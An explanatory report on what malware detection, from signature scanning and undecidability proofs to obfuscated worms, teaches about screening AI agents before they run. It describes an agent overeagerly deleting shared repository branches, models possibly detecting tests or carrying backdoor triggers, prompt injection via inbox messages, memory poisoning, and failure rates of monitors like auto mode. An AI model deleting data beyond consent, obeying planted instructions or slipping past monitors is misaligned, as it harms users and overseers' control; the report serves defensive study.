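# What malware detection teaches about screening AI agents before they run

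## What is being checked when an AI agent is screened before it runs?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) defines malware as a program that somebody covertly inserts into another program in order to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise compromise the victim's machine. For about forty years defenders have tried to recognise such programs before they run, for example with antivirus scanners that inspect email attachments as they arrive. Pre-execution screening is any check that ends in a decision to allow or block a program before it does real work, and people now want the same for AI agents.

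An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, where it can call tools, read the results and act again. While a chatbot can explain how to file an expense claim, *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an agent that transcribes photographed receipts, sorts the expenses and submits them through the employer's system. If the system rejects a hotel charge, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy and try again. Anthropic counts four components in an agent: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs.

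*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) defines agents as "hybrid software systems", part conventional program and part AI model. A screener therefore has no single file to scan and needs different methods for the different parts. Suppose a small firm wants to know what it can inspect before switching on an assistant connected to its office manager's email and files. The assistant summarises messages, drafts replies and finds documents.

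### The parts of an agent

The model weights are the numbers, learned in training and stored in a file, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A screener can compute a hash of the file (a short fingerprint of its contents) and compare it with the one the developer published to see whether the file has been altered. The screener can also check whether the file contains ordinary program code alongside the numbers. Neither check shows how the assistant will behave, for example when it answers an angry supplier. Most firms also have no access to the file. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, whose developers do not release the weights.

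The behaviour that the weights encode has to be checked separately. Reading it directly from the weights is still a research problem, so in practice a screener runs the model on test emails and checks the output. This covers only the emails somebody thought to try. If the model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, the tests will probably miss it unless one of them happens to include the trigger.

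Ordinary software surrounds the model, passing it text and carrying out the actions it requests. A programmer with access to the code can read it line by line, but outsiders often have no access, since 23 of the 30 agents in the index were fully closed products. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how part of this software builds the model's prompt as the agent runs, using the user's request, the session so far, stored preferences, long-term memory and the descriptions of tools and skills. A reviewer can read the code that builds the prompt but can't know what future prompts will contain, because their text does not exist yet.

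This software also changes how the model behaves, so testing the model is not the same as testing the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation by Trajectory Labs in which attackers hid instructions in material that agents read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with full access in the company's coding agent Codex, did what the attackers wanted in 19.03% of attempts. With Codex's automatic review of actions switched on, the figure was 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the study and competes with OpenAI, but this comparison is between two setups of the same OpenAI model.

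The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, for instance that the assistant must never send a message without asking. It is plain text that is easy to read and easy to change. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised prompt change that had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). If only the prompt changed, a check of Grok's weights would have given the same clean result before and after. After a later change to Grok's prompt, the programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025) that new instructions can alter a system's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

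Users can also add skills and tools to an agent. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads and follows. Tools connect the agent to services such as a mailbox or a calendar. A screener can read both, but the harm in a skill may lie in its prose rather than its code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), for example, describes a malicious skill on the marketplace ClawHub that no antivirus engine flagged. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a user can read the code of a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change what it does at any time after the user approves it. A firm that approves a mail connector also hasn't checked the mail that will come through it.

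The remaining thing to check is the agent's permissions. Anthropic explains that users of its apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an assistant may, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. These settings tell a screener the limits of what the assistant can do, provided the surrounding software enforces them, but not what it is likely to do. An assistant with no means of sending mail cannot email a folder of contracts to a stranger, however badly the model behaves.

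Often nobody can check all of these parts. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Published evaluations don't make up for this, since only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, and the index found no information about third-party testing for 23.

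### Scanning, trial runs, detection and containment

Static scanning means inspecting a file without running it. Antivirus products do this mostly by searching for characteristics of known malware. Souppaya and Scarfone rate this approach as highly effective against known malware but much less effective against malware tailored to its target. For the office assistant, static scanning would include hashing the weights, auditing the code, and reading the prompt and the skills.

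In a trial run, the screener starts the program or agent in a test environment and watches what it does before allowing real use. The firm could give the assistant a mailbox full of invented messages and see whether it forwards anything it shouldn't. It is hard to judge how far the result carries over to real use, because a program or model may be able to detect the test.

Runtime detection uses a running program's actions to judge whether it is harmful. The "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second model examines each proposed action that is not on a list of safe ones, and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The second model checks the action before it happens, but by then the agent is already running and has read real material. It also judges only that action, not the agent as a whole. This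 report therefore does not count auto mode as pre-execution screening.

Runtime containment limits what a running program can do, whether or not anyone has judged it harmful. For example, the firm might keep the payroll password somewhere the assistant cannot reach. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach. Anthropic argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the user, the model or an outside attacker is at fault. The term "sandbox" causes some confusion because testers also use sandboxes for trial runs, in which they observe a program safely before making a decision about it. Under containment, the agent does its real work inside the sandbox.

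Souppaya and Scarfone recommend sandboxing on the plain ground that malware incidents "will still occur" however rigorous the prevention.

### Missed threats and false alarms

A yes-or-no check can make two kinds of error. It can pass something harmful (a false negative, or missed threat) or flag something harmless (a false positive, or false alarm). The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a scanner that flags every file has a detection rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%.

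Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode show a tradeoff between false alarms and missed dangerous actions. A fast first filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 actions sampled from ordinary staff use and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. The full system adds a slower review of whatever the first filter flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

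Why would anyone accept nearly three times as many misses? Because harmful items are usually rare, and rarity makes false alarms pile up. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that for this reason the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance. If a proportion p of all items is harmful, d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

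share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* work through a case in which 1% of network traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 connections, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless connections, so about 92% of its alarms are false. If, for illustration, one in a thousand of a coding agent's actions were dangerous, roughly one alarm in ninety would be real with auto mode's first filter alone, and about one in six with the full system.

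People stop reading alarms that are nearly always false. Permission requests are alarms of this kind, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

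A false alarm can also do more harm before launch, when it can stop the firm from using the assistant at all. During a run, it may block one action and make the assistant try another route.

### How far the comparison with malware goes

Comparing AI agents to malware is useful because both act on a person's machine with that person's access, both usually come from strangers, and the person has to decide whether to trust them before seeing everything they will do. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) build on this likeness in *Evasive Intelligence* to compare methods of evaluation. They say explicitly that they are not claiming agents are malware, and they describe agents as "not inherently malicious".

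A malware author wants to cause damage, but an AI agent's developer usually does not. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes further than the user wanted in trying to help, it makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, somebody has planted instructions in what it reads, or the model pursues a goal of its own. Only the planted instructions need a malicious author. Anthropic tested for models pursuing their own goals but said it had not seen this in practice. Its incident log did contain cases of overeagerness, such as an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository.

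The same deletion would have been fine if the user had asked for it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. No inspection before launch can determine consent, because the user has not yet said anything.

The other large difference is that an agent takes instructions from text it reads after launch. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), a study of an agent that people run on their own computers, lists what the model processes in a session: the system prompt, the skill files, the conversation, and the contents of any file or tool result. A screener can check the system prompt and skill files before launch, but not the conversation or the files that arrive later. If a message in the office manager's inbox tells the agent to forward the last ten emails to an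 outside address, an attack known as prompt injection, a vulnerable model might comply.

Ordinary software has a version of the same problem, since attackers have long smuggled database commands into web forms. But defences against that are mature, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists prompt injection as still open. The measured rates vary a good deal with the model and with how hard the attackers try:

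- In the email tests of *LivePI* (2026), planted instructions succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time across five models.
- A public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) drew over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. All 13 proved vulnerable, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.
- In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, Anthropic reports, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newer models in auto mode.

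The zero is a good result, but the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the new ones. Adaptation makes a difference on another benchmark, where Anthropic puts the success rate against Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive ones. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust, so a buyer cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest.

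Memory widens the gap between the inspected agent and the running one over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an agent that handles complaints and stores what it learns. A poisoned attachment causes it to store as a "learned fact" that refunds of a certain kind need no review, and this affects every later complaint of that kind. The agent's weights, code and system prompt could all still match what the screener approved.

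## Can any scanner decide in advance whether a program is harmful?

No scanner can be right about every program, even if the program doesn't change after inspection. Cohen (1987) gave a short proof of this for viruses in *Computer Viruses*, and later writers extended it to other malware and then to AI. These proofs assume that the scanner may never make an error, that it must handle any program, and that the program can run without a time limit. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the answer, so the proofs don't show that scanning is hopeless, though people sometimes read them that way.

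A proof also needs a definition of harm that leaves no room for opinion. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which might be malware, an ad blocker, or a nuisance the user knowingly accepted. Cohen asked only about viruses, defined as programs that can insert a copy of themselves, exact or altered, into other programs, whether or not they do any damage. One of Cohen's examples asks the user's permission and then compresses the files it infects to save disk space.

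The scanner in the proof only has to determine whether a program copies itself into others. That is easier than screening an AI office assistant, which requires judging whether the firm would have wanted a contract forwarded.

### A program that does the opposite of the verdict

Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. It accepts any program, always finishes, and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". D is itself a program, so another programmer can put a copy of it inside a new program, P, which works as follows:

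1. P runs D on P's own code.
2. If D answers "virus", P exits without infecting anything.
3. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program.

If D flags P as a virus, P does nothing and D has raised a false alarm. If D clears P, P spreads and D has missed a virus. Both answers are wrong, so a perfect D cannot exist. Virus detection is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it is a virus.

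The argument holds regardless of how D works or how long it takes. Its designer could add a special rule to recognise P, but that would make it a new detector, and somebody could build a new program to contradict it. P can examine itself because a running program can read its own code from the computer's memory.

Cohen (1984) had already made the argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, a year after demonstrating a working virus on a Unix machine. In each of five trial attacks, the virus gained full rights over the system in under an hour.

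The proof has a small gap, which Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, credit to a 1991 comment by Franz Steinparz. If D is itself a virus, P infects something just by running D, so D can correctly answer "virus". The proof therefore rules out only detectors that are not viruses, though nobody would want any other kind. Cohen had already closed the gap in 1989 with a more formal proof based on the halting problem.

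The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program. Evans shows that a perfect virus detector could. Evans starts with any program and redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy of the file system, which is deleted afterwards, so that the program can't infect anything itself. Evans then adds an infection routine after the program's last step. The combined program infects something only if the original finishes, so a detector that could tell whether the combined program is a virus would also reveal whether the original ever stops.

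### Does it help to watch the program run?

Cohen concluded that precise detection by behaviour is also undecidable. A virus uses the same operating system services as any other program, so a detector that watches behaviour has to tell legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. Cohen's example is a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program. A compiler fits the definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, but only particular inputs make it do so. To know whether an input will cause this, the detector has to judge the input by its appearance, and the first proof showed that no detector can do that without error.

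This argument is looser than the first because it depends on counting a compiler as a virus. The halting problem leads to the same limit more directly. Evans imagines running a program for a million steps to see whether it finishes. Some programs finish after 1,000,001 steps, and a test of any other length would also miss some. Likewise, someone who sees a program cause an infection knows it is a virus, but if they haven't seen one, they can't in general rule out a later infection, however long they watch.

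Someone testing the office assistant on invented emails therefore can't prove it safe, even after seeing a thousand good actions, although a single bad one would prove it harmful. This is true even if the assistant isn't hiding anything.

Evans nevertheless writes that there is "no theoretical reason" why detectors that observe a program and disrupt malicious behaviour could not be perfect. This doesn't contradict Cohen, because Cohen is writing about judging the program itself. Evans's monitor only has to recognise a forbidden action when the program attempts it and then block it, which requires no prediction. A separate theory covers which rules a monitor can enforce this way. Someone still has to specify the forbidden actions without ruling out useful work.

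### One virus that no detector gets right

Even if every scanner fails on some virus, Cohen's proof leaves open the possibility that experts can always build a scanner for a particular virus once they have taken a sample apart. Cohen believed something like this, writing that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme".

In *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, presented at the Virus Bulletin conference in 2000, David Chess and Steve White showed that there are viruses no scanner can detect without error. They treat a virus as a family of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. A simple virus has one member, which copies itself exactly, while a polymorphic virus has many, which look different but do the same thing.

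Their virus, W, has a slot that can hold any other program. Each copy runs the program in its slot with the copy's own code as input. If the program returns "true", the copy exits. Otherwise, the copy puts a randomly chosen program in the slot and spreads. The first copy's slot holds a routine that always returns "false", so that copy spreads.

Any proposed detector for W is wrong about the copy that has that detector in its slot. Such a copy is possible because the slot can receive any program. If the detector classifies the copy as belonging to W, the copy exits without spreading anything, so it does not belong to W. If the detector clears the copy, the copy spreads, so it does belong to W. An appendix to the paper replaces the random choice with a counter that goes through all possible programs in order.

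The difference between the two results lies in the order of "every" and "some":

- Cohen: for every detector, there is some virus that it does not detect perfectly.
- Chess and White: there is some virus that every detector fails to detect perfectly.

In logical notation, with A for a detector and V for a virus, the first statement has the form ∀A ∃V and the second has the form ∃V ∀A. The second implies the first, but not the reverse, just as every lock can have a key that opens it without one key opening them all.

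Chess and White also considered an easier standard, under which a detector for W may also flag programs infected with other viruses but must never flag an uninfected program. No detector for W can meet that standard either.

Chess and White judged that their proof would have little immediate effect on real virus detection. They expected W to survive poorly in the real world, and they expected no customer to complain if a scanner flagged a copy that merely exits, because such a copy is so closely related to programs that do spread. Nobody minds that real scanners would raise false alarms on an enormous number of files that nobody has or ever will have on a computer. In their view, Cohen's theorem is useful in practice because it lets experts dismiss, without studying it, any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown". Their own result shows that even having a sample of a virus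 does not guarantee a detector free of false alarms.

### Rice's theorem

Virus detection is one case of a much broader result that the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. He showed that any non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) put it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. A semantic property concerns what a program computes, not how its text looks, and it is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

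No scanner can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the letter X, because that is a semantic question and Rice's theorem applies. File length and signatures are properties of the program's text, so a scanner can always check whether a file is longer than a megabyte or contains a signature, a stored pattern of bytes that identifies known malware. Errors arise when someone treats the result of such a check as a verdict on what the program will do.

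Liagkou, Nastou and colleagues (2025), in *Construction of Countably Infinite Programs That Evade Malware/Non-Malware Classification*, point out that Rice's theorem is about the inputs a machine accepts, whereas malware is defined by the actions it takes. Two programs could give the same answer to every input while one of them also wiped a disk. They therefore returned to the halting problem, defined malware as a program that performs at least one action from a fixed list, and showed that detecting it is still undecidable. They then extended the result to malware defined by a sequence of individually legitimate actions. An agent that reads a payroll file and later sends an email fits this second definition better than it fits Cohen's definition of a virus.

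### What the proofs leave open

All these results concern a detector that never errs. If some errors are acceptable, a detector's usefulness depends on how few viruses it misses and how few false alarms it raises. The theorems don't establish how low those numbers can go. Cohen suggested accepting both kinds of error to catch a large number of viruses.

Tools built on this basis can do well on problems that are undecidable in general. Selçuk and colleagues describe one by Mihai Christodorescu and others that compares programs with hand-made templates of malicious behaviour and returns either "yes" or "don't know". Perfect template matching is undecidable, but the tool found all seven variants of the email worm Netsky and all seven of Bagle. It found none of the seven variants of Sober, because the prototype could not follow calls into one Microsoft library. It raised no false alarms on harmless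 programs, although it could not disassemble 2.22% of them. Another tool, MineSweeper, looks for behaviour triggered by a condition such as a date. It found the trigger in every malware sample its makers tried, taking between 2 and 28 minutes, but it is not guaranteed to succeed on other samples.

These figures hold for the samples tested, but a malware author can write something different. An error rate of one program in ten thousand is excellent if programs arrive at random, but less so if an attacker can keep trying variants until one passes. The impossibility proofs cover the extreme case, in which an opponent knows the detector completely and designs the program to defeat it.

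Another way out is to restrict which programs are allowed. A program whose instructions never jump backwards always halts, so the halting problem is easy to solve for such programs. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, depends on writing programs in a form that suits proof. It has worked for train scheduling and even for an operating system. A firm could refuse to run any software that came without such a proof, but it would then reject a great deal of harmless software. In the theorem's terms, these rejections are false alarms.

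The proofs also assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Bueno, Compton and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, complain that researchers repeat the undecidability results as a "mantra" without examining this assumption. They studied packing, where malware arrives compressed or encrypted and its real code appears only when it runs. Detecting this behaviour is undecidable for a machine with unlimited resources, decidable when memory is limited, and NP-complete when running time is limited.

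A yes-or-no problem is NP-complete if a "yes" can be checked quickly given the right evidence, and if every other problem with that property can be translated into it. "Quickly" here means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A quick method for one NP-complete problem would give a quick method for all of them, and nobody has found one.

In *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete*, Spinellis (2003) proved that reliably identifying a known virus of limited length is NP-complete if the virus mutates as it spreads. The proof uses another NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by some combination of true and false values for its variables. Spinellis describes a virus in which each generation tries the next combination and passes on a record of whether any has worked. A reliable detector could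 tell whether a copy with a positive record belongs to the family, which would reveal whether the formula can be made true. But a "good-enough" detector that flags every copy of this shape, regardless of its record, needs only a single quick pass over the file. It would raise a few false alarms, but users would probably never encounter them.

In principle, simulating a program for long enough always settles whether it halts on a machine with finite memory. Such a machine has finitely many states, and if it returns to an earlier one, it will repeat itself forever. But even the smallest computers on sale, which Evans puts at about 16 kilobytes of memory (131,072 bits), have 2^131,072 possible states, a number more than 39,000 digits long.

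### From viruses to AI

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. They define a function, Harm(R, D), which should determine whether program R, given input D, will harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), lets R run only if the answer is no.

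The paper's proof resembles the one for viruses. It starts with any program and adds a routine that harms humans after it. The combined program does harm only if the first program finishes, so a Harm function that worked for all programs would solve the halting problem. No such function can therefore exist. To extend this result to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that the machine must be able to simulate any program, that its input can include any input to that program, and that it can take at least one harmful action.

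In this paper, "containment" means predicting harm and then allowing or blocking the program, which is pre-execution screening. The theorem does not cover an agent in a sandbox with no route to the mail server, because nobody has to predict anything there. Cohen had made a related distinction for viruses, finding detection undecidable but isolation provably safe. Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss isolation, but they object to complete isolation because it would make the AI useless, not because of undecidability.

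They also concede that approximate answers are possible, though at best people would have to accept an error rate that could be made arbitrarily small but never zero. In the 2016 preprint of the paper, they observed that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident "for all practical purposes". They doubted this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but computability theory can't settle whether it would.

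The paper was widely covered in the press, and within weeks the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones, which can be predictable. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, because designers could build one without that ability.

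This is logically correct, but it is less reassuring about the agents people now use, because many of them run arbitrary programs as part of their job. If someone asks a fixed coding agent that reliably follows instructions to run a program and delete a folder when the program finishes, the folder's fate depends on whether the program ever finishes. No general procedure can determine that for every program the agent might receive. So the undecidability returns for an agent that runs code, even though the agent itself is one particular program, because its input is arbitrary. CSER's suggestion amounts to withholding the ability to run arbitrary programs, which an office assistant might not need but a coding agent could hardly do without.

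Papers like the one by Alfonseca and colleagues have kept appearing. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. That may be so, but a firm choosing an assistant needs to know how likely it is to run a troublesome program, not just whether it can express one.

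### Models that are certain to stop

Melo and colleagues accept the impossibility result and look for AI systems to which it doesn't apply. They assume a judge, a function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A model counts as aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. No verifier can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, since the model could contain the verifier, run it on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts, much like Cohen's virus.

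Unlike some programs, an ordinary neural network cannot run forever on a single pass, because each pass consists of a fixed number of simple operations such as additions and multiplications. In a language model, a pass turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass, stopping at a set maximum length if the model has not stopped earlier. If the input is at most L bits long, the question is decidable, because a verifier can in principle run the model on each of the about 2^L possible inputs and have the judge assess the output. Where the software picks tokens at random, the verifier has to try the possible picks too.

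How many inputs would that be? Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the input has 100 positions, about enough for a short email. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of inputs is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470.

A computer that had checked 10^18 inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of the 10^470 possible inputs. Most possible inputs are gibberish, but a screener can't skip them, because a backdoor's trigger may be gibberish too.

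Melo and colleagues suggest checking whole regions of inputs at once, rather than one input at a time, because a network treats many neighbouring inputs in the same way. Verifying a network like this is NP-complete in the cases that theorists have studied, which means that no known method is quick for every network. This does not show that the work must grow exponentially with the size of the network. NP-completeness also describes the worst cases, so particular networks may be much easier to verify.

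Melo and colleagues prefer to avoid verification by running the judge on each output as the model produces it and substituting a harmless default whenever the judge rejects it. Every output is then acceptable by construction, but the check happens while the model is running and is only as good as the judge. In their example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and the judge only checks that the answer is between 0 and 1. Nobody knows how to write a function that does the same for a reply to an angry supplier, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

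An agent is not guaranteed to stop, because nothing in its loop fixes the number of rounds. Melo and colleagues show that putting a model that always halts inside such a loop can produce a system that may never halt, in which case the judge might never receive a final output to examine. The agent can also write notes to files and read them back later, so the length of its input no longer limits what it can work with.

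Their remedy is to force the agent to stop, for example with a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They say this makes alignment decidable but does not make the agent aligned. It also does little for someone who wants an answer before launch, because there are too many possible runs to check. If an agent may take 50 rounds and reads a 100-token tool result in each, there are about 10^23,500 possible sequences of results. That count also leaves out everything outside the text, such as whether somebody still needed the folder the agent deleted.

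## What did signature scanning catch, and what did disguised malware do to it?

The impossibility proofs don't rule out scanners that sometimes make mistakes, and companies have sold such scanners since the late 1980s. The classic kind, the signature scanner, compares each file with a list of patterns from malware that somebody has already analysed. Undecidability doesn't prevent this because the scanner only has to look for a match.

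### From hashes to family rules

The narrowest signature is a hash of the whole file. Any change to the file produces an entirely different hash. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin with 2cf24dba5fb0a30e, but the result for "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins with 185f8db32271fe25.

A scanner can look up a file's hash almost instantly in a list of hundreds of millions. A match is practically never a coincidence, because SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results. But a malware author can avoid a match by changing one character anywhere in the file, even in a part that does nothing, because this changes the hash.

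A single byte pattern can match many copies of a malware program, even if they differ elsewhere. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes how scanners usually use such patterns. The scanner searches a program for suspicious sequences of bytes or instructions listed in a database, and flags the program as malware if it finds one. To write a signature, an analyst picks a stretch of code that appears in every copy of the malware but not in ordinary programs. Sixteen bytes can take 256^16, or about 3 × 10^38, different values, so a random file would almost never contain the chosen sixteen. Real programs aren't random, though, because programmers reuse the same libraries. If the analyst picks library code by mistake, the scanner will also flag harmless software that uses that library.

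A rule for a whole family of malware combines several clues. *The real reason why malware detection is hard—and underestimated* (2022), a blog post from the German antivirus company G DATA, defines a signature broadly as a named piece of detection logic, for example a set of patterns plus a condition that the file must meet. The vendor delivers signatures separately from the product, so it can update them often.

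Suppose a post office wants to stop a chain letter. A hash catches only exact photocopies. The pattern "send this to ten friends before midnight" catches every letter with that sentence, whatever the greeting. A rule for the whole family of letters might flag any that contain at least two of five favourite phrases. This would catch versions nobody has seen yet, but it might also flag a newspaper column that makes fun of chain letters.

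Antivirus vendors can tolerate very few false alarms of this sort. The Windows folder of a Windows 10 computer holds roughly 500,000 files, according to G DATA, so a scanner with a false positive rate of 5% would wrongly flag 25,000 of them. G DATA puts the tolerable rate below 0.001%, or fewer than five files. It argues that another layer of defence may still catch a missed threat, while a false alarm usually goes uncorrected.

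A 2014 master's thesis by the post's author had run into this problem. It tested a heuristic, a rule of thumb that looks for oddities in a file instead of known malware, on 49,814 clean files and 103,275 malicious ones. At one setting, the heuristic detected 98.47% of the malware but also flagged 8.81% of the clean files. Cutting the false alarms to 0.17% reduced detection to 37.80%, and the heuristic would still have wrongly flagged about 850 files in that Windows folder. Antivirus products still use hash lists and byte patterns because few other methods make so few mistakes about harmless files with so few resources.

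### Viruses that changed their appearance

The first PC viruses were easy to recognise. Brain, which two brothers in Pakistan wrote in 1986, spread on floppy disks. Every copy had essentially the same code, so a scanner could find it by searching for one byte pattern.

The Cascade virus, which appeared in 1987, made the letters on the screen fall to the bottom. It encrypted most of its own code with a key that varied between infected files, so a pattern taken from the encrypted part of one copy did not match the next. But a processor can't execute encrypted code, so each copy also contained a short, unencrypted decryption routine that stayed the same. Defenders wrote their signatures for this routine instead. It gave them less code to take patterns from, and a harmless program might contain a similar routine, or two unrelated viruses might share one.

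In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote a virus called 1260 that varied the decryption routine too, and by 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger had released the Mutation Engine, a component that other authors could attach to their own viruses. These were the first polymorphic viruses. Defenders could no longer rely on finding a fixed stretch of bytes in the file, and the Mutation Engine let even authors with little skill make viruses of this kind.

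Scanner makers responded with emulation. The scanner runs the beginning of a suspect program on a simulated processor until the program has decrypted itself, then searches the simulated memory for ordinary byte patterns. This works because the decrypted code is the same in every copy. Emulation is static scanning only in a loose sense, since part of the program does run, though it can't affect the real machine. It is also much slower than searching a file, and a scanner that has to check thousands of files can spend only a moment on each.

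G DATA mentions emulation to rebut the idea that antivirus products only compare patterns. Péter Szőr's 2005 textbook *The Art of Computer Virus Research and Defense* already described emulation, along with "X-ray" scanning, which exploits weak encryption to read the hidden code without running it, and scanning the memory of running programs.

Metamorphic viruses, which appeared in the late 1990s, rewrote their entire code for each new copy. They didn't need encryption, so running one in an emulator didn't reveal code that was the same in every copy. Simile, from 2002, had about 14,000 lines of code, roughly 90% of which served only to rewrite the virus. The effort of writing one may explain why such viruses stayed rare, but a good one left defenders no constant bytes to search for. Its behaviour did stay constant, and researchers began to write detectors that looked for that.

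### Three worms in disguise

Moser and colleagues tested both kinds of detector. They built a tool that rewrites a finished program so that it behaves the same but its instructions are much harder to follow without running them. They applied the tool to three email worms, one version of Klez and two of MyDoom, and checked that the worms still worked.

They then scanned the disguised worms with four commercial products and a research detector that ignores the exact bytes. The research detector looks for code that gets the program's own filename from Windows and then copies that file elsewhere, as a worm does when it installs itself. All five detectors had recognised all three worms before they were disguised.

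| Detector | Worms found before | Worms found after |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 3 | 0 |
| Ikarus | 3 | 0 |
| McAfee | 3 | 2 |
| AntiVir | 3 | 2 |
| Research detector | 3 | 0 |

McAfee's two remaining detections relied on a signature that matched only a small part of each worm, some stored data that the disguise had left unchanged. When Moser and colleagues overwrote those bytes, McAfee could no longer detect even the undisguised worms.

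The research detector's failure is more surprising, because its makers designed it to cope with changes in appearance. It first translates machine code back into readable instructions. The disguise ruined that translation, so the detector never examined the program's behaviour. Moser and colleagues expected the template tool by Mihai Christodorescu and others, which had found all the Netsky and Bagle variants, to fail too because it relied on the same translation program. They also built a version of the disguise that no static analyser can fully see through without solving an NP-hard problem, one at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

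Disguising a program this way has few drawbacks for the attacker. When the researchers applied the tool to 774 ordinary Linux programs, only eleven crashed. The code grew by 237% on average and demanding programs ran about 50% slower, but this hardly matters to an attacker using someone else's computer.

Three worms are a small sample, and nobody had yet seen this disguise outside the laboratory. The test shows what a determined attacker could have done in 2007 rather than how often scanners failed that year. The vendors also had no chance to respond with new signatures. But simpler disguises had already evaded commercial scanners. Christodorescu and Jha ran a similar test on three scanners in 2003, in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, and by 2007 Moser and colleagues treated it as established that simple code changes were enough to evade pattern matching.

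Moser and colleagues considered flagging any program that shows signs of disguise, but rejected the idea because honest companies also disguise their programs to protect intellectual property. They recommended running the code instead, since most disguises stop working once it runs.

### Packers

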